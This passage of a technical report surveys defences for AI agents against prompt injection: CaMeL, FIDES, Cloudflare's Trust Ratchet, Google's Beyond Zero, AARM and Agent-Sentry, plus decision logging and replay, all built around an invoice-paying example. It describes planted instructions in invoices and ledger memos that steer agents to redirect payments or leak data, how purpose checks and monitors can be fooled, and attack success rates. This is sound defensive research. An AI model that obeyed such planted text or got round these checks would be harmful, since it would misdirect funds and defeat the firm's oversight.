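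On a larger benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without protection and in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL. They never succeeded when the agents sent each other instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. The firm would need something similar if its invoice agent passed payments to a second agent.

Garby and colleagues tried to remove these weaknesses by designing a small programming language for agents and using a computer to prove its flow-tracking rules correct. Their banking agent also lets the planning model declare in advance that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data (endorsement). With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks without an attack. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

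Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false request, and the agent followed the user's instruction. Flow control could have stopped the payment by forbidding the endorsement, but then the agent could not have paid a genuine request either. The researchers describe this as a limit of flow control in general, and note that the CaMeL team had already excluded this case from the attacks its design is meant to stop.

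### Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet

In Cloudflare's access model, the Trust Ratchet removes some of the agent's capabilities for the rest of the task after the agent reads protected data. This is blunter than tracking which sentence influenced which argument. The policy lists in advance which reads have this effect and what each one removes, so the agent's model has no part in the decision.

Silverlock's example is the nightly agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. When the task starts, the agent is allowed to fetch the report, read the ledgers, contact the processor's support desk about certain problems and post a summary to the finance team's channel.

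1. The agent requests the report. The policy classes it as protected, so the harness receives it but does not yet show it to the model.
2. The system withdraws access to the processor and its support desk. Only the two ledgers and the finance channel remain.
3. The harness cancels any work that relies on the old permissions, and the network closes the affected connections. Each component confirms the change.
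4. The harness releases the report, and the agent goes on to read the ledgers.
5. A memo in one of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, and the harness refuses. If it tries to connect to the support desk directly, the network refuses.

The agent's limits would have allowed the support request a few minutes earlier. Parts of a task can run at the same time, so the harness waits for every confirmation. Otherwise, one part might send the data out while another was still closing connections. If a confirmation doesn't arrive, the model never gets the report.

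The summary is also limited to a status and numerical totals, with no free text, and can go only to the finance channel. A general messaging tool would have left an easy way to send the account history out.

The lost capabilities do not return during the task, and no person can restore them. To get them back, someone has to authorise a new task. Protected data moved into the new task normally keeps its restrictions, so restarting does not bypass them. FIDES in Microsoft's toolkit is more flexible because it can ask a person to approve an action that breaks a policy. This would help a user with an unusual request, but it would also let a tired user approve an action that leaks data.

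The ratchet is close to the ban on visible actions that Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive. It is tolerable for the nightly job because someone knew in advance exactly what output the job needed. An agent that answers varied questions would lose much more of its usefulness.

Silverlock presents the ratchet as part of a reference architecture and gives no test results for it, so it cannot be compared numerically with CaMeL and FIDES. He notes that it cannot prevent a leak if an attacker controls an approved destination, the permitted output allows too much detail, or data can leave by an unmonitored route. A broad policy will also block harmless work, especially when the data categories are coarse. For example, if the firm classed every email as protected, the agent might be unable to contact suppliers after reading a lunch invitation.

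### Removing the ability to change payees

Silverlock designed the ratchet mainly to prevent leaks, but the same mechanism could protect the supplier list from a misleading invoice. The firm's policy could specify that opening any attachment from outside the firm has these effects:

| Capability | Before the first attachment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and purchase orders | Yes | Yes |
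| Pay a verified account within the firm's limits | Yes | Yes |
| Add a payee or change an account number | Yes | No |
| Send free-text email outside the firm | Yes | No |

Suppose the manager has confirmed one supplier's new bank details by phone and asks the agent to update them before paying this week's invoices. The agent makes the change, which is safe because it has read only the manager's instruction. It then asks for the first attachment. The harness removes the last two capabilities in the table before giving the model the attachment's text.

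Later, the agent opens the $4,800 invoice. If the model follows the hidden instruction and tries to replace the supplier's account number, the harness blocks the change. The model can still propose paying the account on file, or leave the invoice unpaid and report the discrepancy. If the supplier really has changed banks, the manager can confirm the new number and type it into a new task that does not include the invoice.

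The policy needs separate rules for the amount and the account number. If it required both to come from trusted data, the agent could never pay anything, because the amount comes from the invoice, which is untrusted. The firm might accept an untrusted amount up to $5,000 but require a trusted account number. A thief could then no longer redirect the payment, though a dishonest supplier could still inflate it.

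Even a trusted account number is harder to obtain than it sounds. In FIDES, the result of a tool call inherits labels from everything that went into it:

label(result) = label(call) ⊔ label(arguments) ⊔ label(data read)

If the agent uses a supplier name from the invoice to look up an account in the firm's own list, the result is rightly untrusted, because whoever wrote the name chose which supplier gets the money. The firm could accept this risk and have ordinary software mark any account on the list as trusted. It would then be relying on the list and on some other check that the supplier is owed the money.

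The ratchet would sometimes inconvenience the manager. If the agent opens its first invoice at nine and a supplier phones at midday with new bank details, the agent cannot update the list until someone starts another task, even though the manager is entitled to order the change.

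## Should the check also judge the agent's purpose?

The harness refuses the midday change of bank details because its policy depends on what the agent has read, regardless of what the manager has since asked for. Leaving the manager's request out of the check can also let a bad payment through. For example, the fixed limits allow the agent to pay an approved supplier's $4,800 invoice for goods the firm never ordered. A careful clerk would also consider whether the payment made sense. Some designers want software to make that judgement before an action runs.

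### Actions that depend on the task

Deleting database records looks dangerous, but it is the right action if the user has asked the agent to "clean up my test data". In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) uses this example to argue that a check needs to consider the user's request. In another example, an agent has permission to read customer records and send email. If the user wants a sales summary for the firm's leaders, the agent has no reason to email an outside partner after reading those records.

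The mismatch can also develop gradually. Suppose a user asks for help preparing for a meeting about the Johnson account. The agent looks up the account and reads emails from Johnson's staff, one of which mentions a competitor's prices. It searches for the competitor, finds a reference to a market analysis, and eventually opens confidential strategy documents. No attacker is involved, and each step follows plausibly from the previous one, but the user didn't need the strategy documents for a routine meeting.

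A fixed rule could block the agent from those documents, but the agent would be useless to someone preparing a strategy meeting. A purpose check, which compares the action with the task, could in principle allow access when the task calls for it and block it otherwise.

### Google's Beyond Zero

In 2014 Google described BeyondCorp, a security model that checked the user and the device before giving access to an application, rather than trusting requests just because they came from inside the company's network. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, May 2026) proposed a successor that makes a separate decision about each action a person or agent takes on each piece of data.

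Fixed policies form the "floor", a minimum standard that applies to every action. Above the floor is a reasoning engine, a group of AI systems that assess whether an action is safe in its context. The engine uses personnel and project records to identify who is acting and what work they have been assigned, and an AI analysis of how sensitive the data is. Most of this analysis happens in advance, because making people wait for a model at every click would be too slow.

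The engine returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny or challenge. A challenge requires more evidence, such as a written reason, a touch of a security key or a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, the system can also impose a "containment", which removes some or all of a user's access for longer.

Valente and Zalewski illustrate the design with SalesGenie, an internal agent that is allowed to read sales reports.

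1. SalesGenie tries to open a highly confidential planning document on a user's behalf.
2. The older BeyondCorp check passes, because the agent and the user both have valid credentials and may read sales reports.
3. The engine finds that the user works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other material unrelated to that work. Usually only the strategy and finance teams open this document.
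4. A policy requires a matching work assignment for data this sensitive, and the user has none.
5. The system issues two challenges. The user must confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, and then get approval from the team that owns it.
6. The user fails the challenges. After a slower analysis of recent activity, the system restricts the user's access.

The example leaves out what the user asked SalesGenie to do. Beyond Zero can check whether an agent's actions reflect the user's intention by collecting the agent's prompts and plans. But here the engine relies on the user's job, decides by a rule about work assignments, and leaves the question of intent to the user.

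A person's job is a rough guide to the purpose of a particular action. A salesperson would face the same challenges even if the head of strategy had just asked them to check one figure. If a planted instruction led a finance employee's agent to open the document, the engine might allow it because the job would match. The invoice agent has this second problem, because the finance manager's agent is supposed to pay suppliers.

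The paper contains no measurements. In July, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) reported in *Going Beyond Zero* that early internal prototypes and deployments were helping Google detect access abuse and protect intellectual property better. They gave no figures but promised further papers with data from the implementation. In September, InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* noted that Google had set no dates for these. It also quoted Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, who called the paper "aspirational" and pointed out that some components did not yet exist. Neither of Google's publications shows how often the engine stops a harmful action or blocks a legitimate one.

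### AARM's comparison with the user's request

AARM, which Errico published in February 2026, is an open specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they run. It gives the user's original request a more direct role than the SalesGenie example does. The system stores that request at the start of a session and adds to the record after every action:

C_n = C_(n−1) ∪ {a_n, o_n, δ_n}

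C_n is the session's context after action n, a_n is the action and o_n is its result. The last term, δ_n, contains facts that software derives from them, such as how sensitive the data is and whether the agent has moved beyond the expected resources. The policy evaluates each new action together with this context.

Errico divides the actions that need special treatment into four categories, three of which depend on context. The examples from the invoice agent are hypothetical.

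| Category | Verdict without context | Effect of the context | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Deny | None | Deleting the firm's payment records |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | Deny if the action does not fit the request | Emailing a competitor after opening a supplier's contract |
| Context-dependent allow | Deny | Allow, or ask a person, if the action clearly fits the request | Changing an account number on the manager's instruction |
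| Context-dependent defer | Allow or deny | Suspend the action if the evidence is missing or conflicting | Paying one of two invoices that have the same number |

Many of these checks do not require software to interpret anyone's purpose. One of Errico's sample policies blocks email to outside addresses once the agent has read personal data. That is a fixed rule about the agent's history, much like Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet.

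The comparison with the user's request comes from a measure called semantic distance. A model converts the request and the proposed action into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. For the original request r_0 and the current action a_n, the distance is

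d(r_0, a_n) = 1 − cosine(embed(r_0), embed(a_n))

so a higher number means that the action is further from the request. In Errico's illustration, an email about customer data to an outside partner has a distance of 0.72 from a request to summarise sales for the leadership. The system can also track the distance over a whole session, to catch gradual drift like that in the Johnson example. Errico sets no universal threshold and leaves each organisation to find one by testing harmless and harmful sequences of actions.

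Semantic distance may work when the subject changes, as it does between a client meeting and a strategy document, but it is much less suited to payments. A payment to a supplier's real account and one to a thief's account differ only in a few digits, so both are probably about equally close to "pay the invoices due this week". Opening the mailbox, which the agent has to do, might be further from that request than either payment. If the manager had said to prepare the payments but not send them, sending them would still be close to the request's wording.

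AARM only recommends the measure, although it requires every compliant system to compare actions with the user's intent in some way. Errico describes how to test each requirement but reports no experiment, so AARM has no published rate of missed attacks or false refusals. Errico also leaves open whether anyone can build a reliable intent classifier, or whether some attacks will always look the same as legitimate work.

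The check's position also affects what information it has and how easily it can be bypassed. A check inside the agent's own software has access to the full request and conversation, but it is easier to bypass than a separate gateway in front of the tools. The gateway has the user's request only if another component passes it on. A monitor in the operating system is the hardest of the three to bypass, but it has no access to the conversation, and AARM does not accept it as sufficient on its own.

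### Objections to judging purpose

Fatmi's Faramesh boundary applies fixed rules to a standard form of each action. Fatmi argues that software inside the trusted component should not interpret meaning at all, because interpreting the agent's intent would destroy determinism (the guarantee that identical inputs always give the same verdict) and with it the ability to replay a decision.

Fatmi also gives a short proof that a boundary like Faramesh cannot determine whether the intent behind an action was correct. Write Canon(I) for the standard form of a proposal I. If two proposals have the same standard form,

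Canon(I_1) = Canon(I_2)

then the boundary has to treat them identically, even if one had a good purpose and the other a bad one. Paying for goods the firm received and paying the same supplier the same amount for goods it never ordered can have the same standard form.

This shows that purpose cannot be judged from the action alone, but it does not rule out using other evidence. Fatmi's design already treats human approval as part of the recorded state, and Fatmi suggests adding risk scores in the same way. A purpose check could run separately, with its verdict recorded as another input. Replaying the decision would then use the recorded verdict, but would not show whether the purpose check would reach it again.

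Determinism also has limited value when the rules don't include the relevant fact. Faramesh would approve the false invoice every time, and the firm would lose $4,800 with each approval.

Cloudflare's objection is harder to answer. Silverlock points out that an attacker can influence a system's estimate of intent through the same text that misleads the agent, and writes that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." For example, a purpose check that reads a forged memo approving early payment for all suppliers may be misled in the same way as the agent.

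Designers could give the purpose check only the manager's request and the proposed tool call, without any outside text. The memo could then influence the verdict only through the call. But the check would also be unable to read the invoice, so it could not determine whether the invoice was due or what it was for.

Some evidence suggests that models make unreliable guards. Michael and Roesner note that AI guardrails are vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. Yan cites the AmPermBench benchmark, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Fixed rules also most need supplementing when instructions are vague.

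Silverlock accepts that inferred intent can inform a decision about risk. He thinks Cloudflare's model and Google's "fit together", because tighter limits on each task leave Google's engine with fewer actions to judge. The remaining disagreement is whether a judgement of purpose should ever be enough to release an action.

### What a measured system achieved

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that uses a model to judge purpose only when simpler checks cannot decide. The system handles each consequential action in up to three steps.

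1. A classifier compares the action with patterns from the agent's earlier legitimate runs, including the order of the tool calls and the source of each argument. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. For an ambiguous action, software checks whether the sensitive values are already on an approved list and came from trusted sources. If so, the action runs.
3. A model compares any remaining action with the user's request. It also receives a short, clearly marked excerpt of any relevant outside text.

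On two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the whole system blocked 94.3% of the injection attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of the harmless runs. These figures combine all three steps, so they do not separately measure how well the model judges purpose.

These results would be good for a spam filter, but they are less reassuring for payments because an attacker who can keep trying will look for the 5.7% of attacks that get through. Sequeira and colleagues also say their system isn't meant to handle ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices. The finance manager's instruction isn't quite that vague, but it also leaves the agent to work out which invoices to pay.

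### Letting the purpose check only add restrictions

One compromise gives the purpose check the power to stop an action but never to release one. If "deny" is stricter than "defer", and "defer" is stricter than "permit", the rule is

final verdict = the stricter of (fixed limits, purpose check)

An action then runs only if the fixed limits permit it and the purpose check does not object:

actions that run ⊆ actions the fixed limits permit

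This preserves the main guarantee of the fixed limits. An attacker who completely fools the purpose check gains nothing beyond what those limits allow. If a planted sentence causes the check to accept a stranger's account as the supplier's, the payment still fails because the account is not on the firm's list. The guarantee would weaken if the firm came to rely on the purpose check and loosened its fixed limits, for example by raising the $5,000 ceiling.

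None of the three designs follows this rule completely. AARM's "context-dependent allow" category can turn a default refusal into permission. Agent-Sentry's model can release an action that the first two steps left undecided. Beyond Zero keeps its floor, but Valente and Zalewski expect that a mature version could drop some routine controls when the risk looks low. For example, someone who arrives at the usual place and time might not have to touch a security key. Under the compromise, the engine could require an extra touch but could not waive one required by the fixed policy.

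The designers want to relax controls because fixed limits also block legitimate work. Under the compromise, the purpose check could not unblock the genuine $7,000 invoice that the manager wants paid, or let the agent update bank details after opening an attachment. Someone would have to change the limit or start a new task.

The purpose check would also add false refusals. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 payments, two of them for false invoices, and the check wrongly stops 4.9% of the genuine ones, the share of harmless runs that Agent-Sentry blocked. It would stop about 49 genuine payments. Even if it caught both false invoices, the manager would have to find them among 51 held payments. This is only an illustration, since Agent-Sentry's tests covered whole runs and injected instructions, not false invoices. But even a fairly accurate check could bring back the approval fatigue that automatic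 limits were supposed to reduce.

A mistaken refusal can have worse consequences than a delayed payment. In Beyond Zero, lifting some containments might require the security team to interview the user and their manager. The purpose check also gives attackers a new way to do harm. A stranger who cannot redirect a payment might plant text that makes a genuine invoice look suspicious, so that the supplier isn't paid.

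The check would slow down legitimate work too. Errico estimates that computing embeddings may add tens to hundreds of milliseconds per action, while simple fixed rules can take less than a millisecond. At 100 milliseconds per call, a turn with 300 tool calls would take 30 seconds longer. Google's advance analysis and Agent-Sentry's early steps reduce this delay by avoiding slow reasoning for most actions.

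Waiting for a person takes much longer. AARM holds any action that depends on the result of a deferred one, but recommends letting unrelated work continue. If nobody decides in time, AARM denies the deferred action by default. It also limits how many actions can wait at once and refuses any beyond that limit. For the invoice agent, one doubtful payment doesn't have to delay the others, but a long queue could stop the agent from paying anyone.

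### The false invoice

Whether a purpose check catches the false $4,800 invoice depends mainly on the information the check receives. If it receives only the manager's instruction and the payment call, the payment looks right, because the manager asked the agent to pay invoices and this payee is an approved supplier. Also reading the invoice might not help, since the dishonest supplier wrote it to look genuine.

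If the check can also search the firm's purchasing records, it may find no order for the goods. It could then hold the payment and tell the manager why. The manager could lift the hold by approving the payment, but the payment would still have to pass the fixed limits.

The table shows how the compromise would handle this invoice and several other payments. In these examples, the firm has verified its suppliers' account numbers and the agent has already paid $10,000 that day.

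| Proposed payment | Fixed limits | Purpose check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,800 for goods the firm received | Permit | No objection | The payment runs |
| The same payment, which the purpose check misjudges | Permit | Objection | The manager has to review a genuine payment |
| $4,800 for goods never ordered, without access to purchasing records | Permit | No objection | The firm loses the money |
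| The same false invoice, with access to purchasing records | Permit | Objection | The manager can stop the payment |
| $4,800 to a stranger's account, with text that fools the purpose check | Deny | No objection | The payment fails |
| $7,000 for a genuine invoice | Deny | No objection | The payment fails, although the manager wants it |

In the fourth case, a fixed rule requiring a matching purchase order would do the same job faster and more predictably. A purpose check is more useful for unusual bills that no rule covers, such as a cleaning company billing the firm for laptops, or a lawyer's bill three times the usual size for work that never needs a purchase order. The check may miss some of these, but the firm would be no worse off than with the fixed limits alone.

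The firm could turn repeated objections into fixed rules. If the purpose check kept holding payments that had no purchase order, the manager could require one and leave the purpose check for less predictable cases. In a similar process in Cloudflare's model, software reviews records of past runs and proposes changes to the limits for future tasks. A person has to approve each change, partly because an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine.

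## What can be replayed after an action, and what does replay show?

Suppose the agent pays the false $4,800 invoice on Monday. On Thursday, the finance manager discovers that the firm never ordered the goods and wants to know how the payment got through. An engineer offers to "replay" it, which could mean rerunning any of three things.

| What runs again | What comes out | Will it match the original? |
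|---|---|---|
| The authorisation decision | A verdict: permit, defer or deny | Yes, if the firm kept the inputs and the rules |
| The model | A new proposal, possibly for a different action | Sometimes, if someone controls the model, its prompt and the computers it runs on |
| The effects | A second payment | Often impossible, because the first payment has already changed the world |

Security engineers also use the word for an attack. In a replay attack, someone reuses an old approval to make an action run again.

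### Re-running the decision

Replaying a Faramesh decision means running the same function again on the stored action, policy and system state. Replay runs no tools, changes no state and does not involve the model, so it introduces no randomness.

Fatmi gives a worked example of a decision record, for an agent that wants to send an email.

| Field | Value in the example | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
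| Action hash | 6f3c8c1a…d2b9 | The exact email, including recipient, subject and text |
| Policy version | policies:v12 | The rules in force at the time |
| State digest | 9b7e01…11a0 | The facts the rules could use, such as running totals |
| Verdict | Defer | The result |
| Time | 1737169200 | When the decision happened, in seconds |
| Previous record's hash | b5a92d…e410 | The record's place in the log |

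In the example, replaying the decision with the same action, policy and state returns "defer" again. With either a tighter policy or a changed state, it returns "deny". For the invoice agent, the tighter policy might be a new rule requiring a purchase order, and the changed state might be a higher total for the day.

A replay needs more than the record itself, contrary to what Fatmi writes, because a hash identifies data without containing it. To run the function, someone has to look up the action, the policy and the state that the record refers to, and Fatmi's design makes keeping them in full optional. A firm that kept only the record could check whether a copy of Monday's supplier list was genuine, but it could not recreate the list.

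The stored state includes any human approval. If the manager approved a payment, the replay reuses that approval and does not test whether the manager would give it again.

### Trying a different policy on old decisions

Replay can also show what a new rule would have done. The firm could run last month's payments through the purchase-order rule in an afternoon instead of waiting a month for shadow mode results. Fatmi tried this with a stricter policy and found that it denied some actions that had previously been permitted. The paper defines a "replay flip-rate" for such changes but does not report one.

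The old records may lack the facts that the new rule needs. If Monday's policy ignored purchase orders, nobody had a reason to include them in the stored state. The firm would have to get them from its purchasing system, which may have changed since.

Changing one verdict can also change later ones. Suppose the agent proposed five payments of $4,800 on the same day. The first four brought the total to $19,200, so the $20,000 limit blocked the fifth. If the purchase-order rule had blocked the first payment, the total before the fifth would have been $14,400, and the fifth would have passed. Replaying each decision with its recorded state misses this, because the record for the fifth payment still contains $19,200. The firm would need to recalculate the total after each payment in order. Even then, it would be assuming that the agent would have proposed the same payments after a refusal.

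### What chained hashes can reveal

Each Faramesh record includes the hash of the one before it:

link_n = hash(record_n, link_(n−1))

If someone changes Monday's verdict from "permit" to "deny" to hide a mistake, the hash of Monday's record will no longer match the copy in the next record. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will notice.

Someone who controls the whole log could also recalculate every later hash, producing a chain with no mismatches. Fatmi calls the chain tamper-evident, not tamper-resistant, and relies on trusted software to build and store the log. An auditor who kept a copy of an earlier link could detect the rewriting, because the new chain would not contain that link.

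Removing the most recent records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, although Fatmi also writes that any deletion breaks the chain. Only someone with a later link or an independent count could tell that records were missing.

The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent paid through a browser signed in to the bank, Faramesh would make no decision about the payment and the log would have no gap. The log also leaves out what happened after each decision, so it cannot show that a tool stopped after a refusal. To find such cases, the firm would have to compare the log with its bank statement. A payment with no matching "permit" would mean that something had bypassed the check.

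### Reused approvals and duplicate requests

A replay attack reuses a genuine approval. Suppose an attacker copies the signed permit for a $4,800 payment and submits it again after the payment has run. The signature is still valid, and the repeated action still matches the hash. Binding a permit to an action prevents someone from using it for a different payment, but not from repeating the same one.

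Preventing that requires an expiry time or a limit on the number of uses, and Faramesh permits can have both. Revoking a permit doesn't undo a payment that has already been made.

A network fault can cause the same problem without an attacker if the harness gets no reply and resends the request. Faramesh handles duplicates by giving each action hash an entry that moves from "none" to "pending" to "final". Only one worker can move the entry to "final", and the others wait and receive the same decision.

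Fatmi tested a million copies of one request. The request never ran twice, and every copy received a consistent decision. In another test, 500 copies waited for a single human approval. All 500 received the same result, half of them within 2.1 milliseconds of the approval.

These tests used one workstation with a local log, so they are weak evidence about a service spread across several machines. Fatmi also reports no test in which the system crashed after a bank had accepted a payment but before the log recorded it. After such a crash, the firm's software might be unable to determine whether to retry the payment. If the bank rejects repeated payment references, the software could retry with the same reference without paying twice.

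### AARM's receipts and Cloudflare's activity log

A Faramesh record is designed to let someone check a decision. Errico's AARM specification and Cloudflare's access model also record what happened next.

| | Faramesh's decision records | AARM's receipts | Cloudflare's Agent Activity Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each entry covers | One authorisation decision | One action, with its decision and outcome | An event reported by a control point, such as the harness or the network |
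| Main contents | Action hash, policy version, state digest, verdict | Parameters, session context, identities, matched policy, reason, any approval | Task, principal, operation, scope, resource, policy result |
| Includes the outcome | No | Yes | Yes |
| How someone can detect a change | Chained hashes | A signature on each receipt | Depends on the storage system |

AARM requires each receipt to carry a signature that anyone with the public key can check offline. A valid signature shows that the receipt has not changed since it was signed, but not whether other receipts are missing. Errico recommends, but does not require, a hash chain for the session context, and lists chained storage for receipts as future work. Errico also warns that the receipt store is a valuable target.

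A receipt helps with the false invoice because it includes the result of the payment and the name of any approver. It would support an exact replay only if the firm also kept the old policy.

Cloudflare's log is meant for investigators who don't yet know which action to examine. It links each event to a task and to the person the agent was working for, so they can search for everything done on the finance manager's behalf. It also distinguishes reading data from changing it. Silverlock points out that an agent that read ten thousand records poses a very different risk from one that modified ten thousand.

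The log covers only what the control points can observe. The network may record that the agent connected to a bank but not what it sent, because the traffic is encrypted. Silverlock wants organisations to disclose such gaps. He also notes that a failure in the reporting software can cause gaps, so an absence of entries does not mean that nothing happened.

### Re-running the model

None of these records shows why the agent proposed the payment, so the engineer might rerun Monday's prompt to see whether the model makes the same proposal.

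A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software usually picks one with the help of a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, express the result as

output = D(P(context), R)

P gives the probabilities, D is the procedure for choosing tokens, and R is the state of the random number generator. If these and the numerical details of the computation stay the same, the output is the same. One different token early on can lead the agent to a different tool call, which returns different information and changes the rest of the run.

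Someone who runs the model can easily save R, but keeping the numerical details the same is harder. Computers round results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Services process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get different probabilities depending on how busy the service is. This can change the output even at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most likely token.

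*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these differences across several models, batch sizes and types of processor. They were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A re-run is therefore most likely to differ where the model was close to choosing something else, such as asking about an invoice before paying it.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of a small open model gave identical outputs in the lab's test. The baseline version reduced throughput, the amount of text produced in a given time, by about 61.5%.

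That slowdown can affect other users too. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when a single request in a batch needed reproducible output, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%. The paper's method generates text the fast way, checks it and redoes any part that fails, so most of the extra computation goes to the requests that need reproducible output. Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now include the fixed-order approach, according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026).

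These methods help a firm that runs its own model. A customer of a hosted service usually has no control over batching, and the provider may replace the model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns of differences over time and provides a "fingerprint" for tracking changes to the system. The fingerprint can show that something has changed, but it doesn't give the customer access to the earlier model.

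### Running the effects again

A full re-run would also repeat the tool calls, so re-running the $4,800 payment would pay the dishonest supplier twice. Errico separates reversible effects from irreversible ones, such as a sent email or a money transfer, and from those that set off further changes in other systems.

The tools might not return the same information during a replay. By Thursday, the mailbox contains messages that weren't there on Monday, and the supplier list may have changed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore suggest using saved snapshots, recorded tool results or simulated services. The engineer could give the model Monday's invoice text and connect it to a simulated bank.

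Replaying a run with recorded replies works as long as the model repeats its original steps. If it emails the supplier before paying this time, there is no recorded reply to give it. Someone has to invent one, and the rest of the run is then a simulation of what might have happened.

### Asking why the agent proposed the payment

The easiest way to find the reason for the payment is to ask the agent or read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Silverlock argues that this account cannot be the main evidence because planted text can shape it as well as the agent's actions, which is also why he distrusts inferred intent. If someone plants a sentence saying that the supplier confirmed a change of bank, the agent may repeat it as the explanation. The agent can also make an honest mistake and explain it just as confidently. Its account may still help an investigator decide where to look.

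Having another model read the whole transcript is also unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the best method on the Who&When benchmark identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time.

*Causal Agent Replay* instead changes one step, reruns the agent and checks whether the outcome changes. In its example, a customer's message contains an instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund tool call only carried out a decision made one step earlier, though it is the step that most obviously looks at fault.

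For a redirected payment, the engineer could run the agent several times with the account number on the invoice and several times without it. If the money went to the stranger only when the number was present, the invoice very probably caused the choice of account. The result would be the same if the supplier had really changed banks, so finding the cause does not show whether anyone did something wrong.

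### How causal tests can mislead

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that such tests can go wrong even when the true cause is known. He built an artificial decision with four steps. The first and third are coin flips that affect nothing. The second retrieves a fact, r, which is either 0 or 1. The fourth acts on that fact, copying it 90% of the time and reversing it otherwise. The outcome depends equally on the fact and the action:

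outcome = ½ × fact + ½ × action

One way to test a step is to resample it and rerun every later step with fresh randomness. With this method, the useless first step always had exactly the same measured effect as the retrieval, because resampling the first step also changed the retrieval that followed.

A better method keeps the later randomness as it was in the original run. Both useless steps then score zero, as they should. But the retrieval also scores zero in about one run in ten. These are the runs in which the fourth step reverses the fact, so that

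outcome = ½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½

whatever the value of r. The retrieval affects the outcome in two ways that cancel out. A score of zero therefore does not prove that a step did nothing.

A step also scores zero if the model would make the same choice every time, because drawing it again changes nothing. If the agent always copies the account number from the invoice, this test cannot measure how much the copying mattered, but a test that changes the invoice could.

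The question of which step caused an outcome can also have more than one reasonable answer. Mahale compared two rules for identifying the cause on 60 runs of the artificial decision. The first rule picked the last step that made a difference, after which the outcome was inevitable. This was the fourth step in every run. The second rule picked the step with the largest effect, which was the retrieval in 52 runs.

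Mahale's better method needs a record of the randomness in the original run, and its accuracy depends on the numerical differences between batches. He planned an experiment on a live system but didn't have access to one, so these results come only from the artificial example.

### Tracing where the account number came from

An investigator may need only part of the explanation. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues that a ranking with one "primary" cause cannot answer every question an auditor might ask. For the redirected payment, the question "Which rule allowed this?" leads to the list of approved suppliers, while "Where did the account number come from?" leads to the invoice.

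The second question is easier to answer if the harness tracks the sources of values during the run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, lists what such a record needs to include: the tool, the values passed to it, the result, and the later steps that used the result. Designs such as CaMeL already track the sources of values to block unsafe actions, and an investigator could use the same information afterwards.

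*AttriGuard* (2026) looks for the cause of an action before the action runs. It checks whether the user's task would still justify a tool call if outside text could supply facts but not give orders. This should catch an instruction to email a stranger, but it may miss a false account number on an invoice, because invoices are supposed to supply account numbers.

These methods are still at an early stage. According to Mahale, the survey found no agreed definitions for measuring how well a system traces an action and no test that the field had adopted.

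### Legal duties and privacy

The European Union's AI Act contains a logging duty that will clearly cover some agents, but it does not apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by certain product safety laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date from 2 August 2026.

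The duty depends on what a system does, not on whether it is an agent. It would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that pays suppliers.

Providers and users of high-risk systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. Its author, who is developing a log-signing tool, acknowledges that Article 12 does not say "tamper-proof". Article 12 also does not require records that would let someone replay a decision.

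Since 2 August 2026, Article 86 has given people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems. Mahale points out that the logs that could support such an explanation will not be compulsory for another sixteen months.

Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. The invoice agent's prompts might include employees' emails, contract terms and the home addresses of self-employed suppliers. Saving every prompt creates a second copy of this data, often where more people can read it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act, so anyone required to keep logs must still protect the personal data in them.

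Silverlock argues that logs can be useful without whole prompts, the model's reasoning or its replies. This is true when the logs are used to find out what an agent did and which rule allowed it. But an engineer who wants to rerun the model, or test which sentence caused a payment, needs the whole prompt.

A firm could keep the hashes permanently and delete the data behind them after a set time. The chain would still be valid, but nobody could replay the older decisions. The hashes alone could also reveal information, because someone who knows everything about a payment except the amount may be able to find it by calculating the hash for each possible amount until one matches.

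### Reading the result of a replay

When the engineer replays Monday's decision, the function returns "permit" again. The payment was within every limit and the check worked as designed, so the manager should look at the policy, which did not require a purchase order.

If the replay had returned "deny", the engineer would have to investigate whether the checker had a fault on Monday, the stored state was incomplete, or someone had changed the record.

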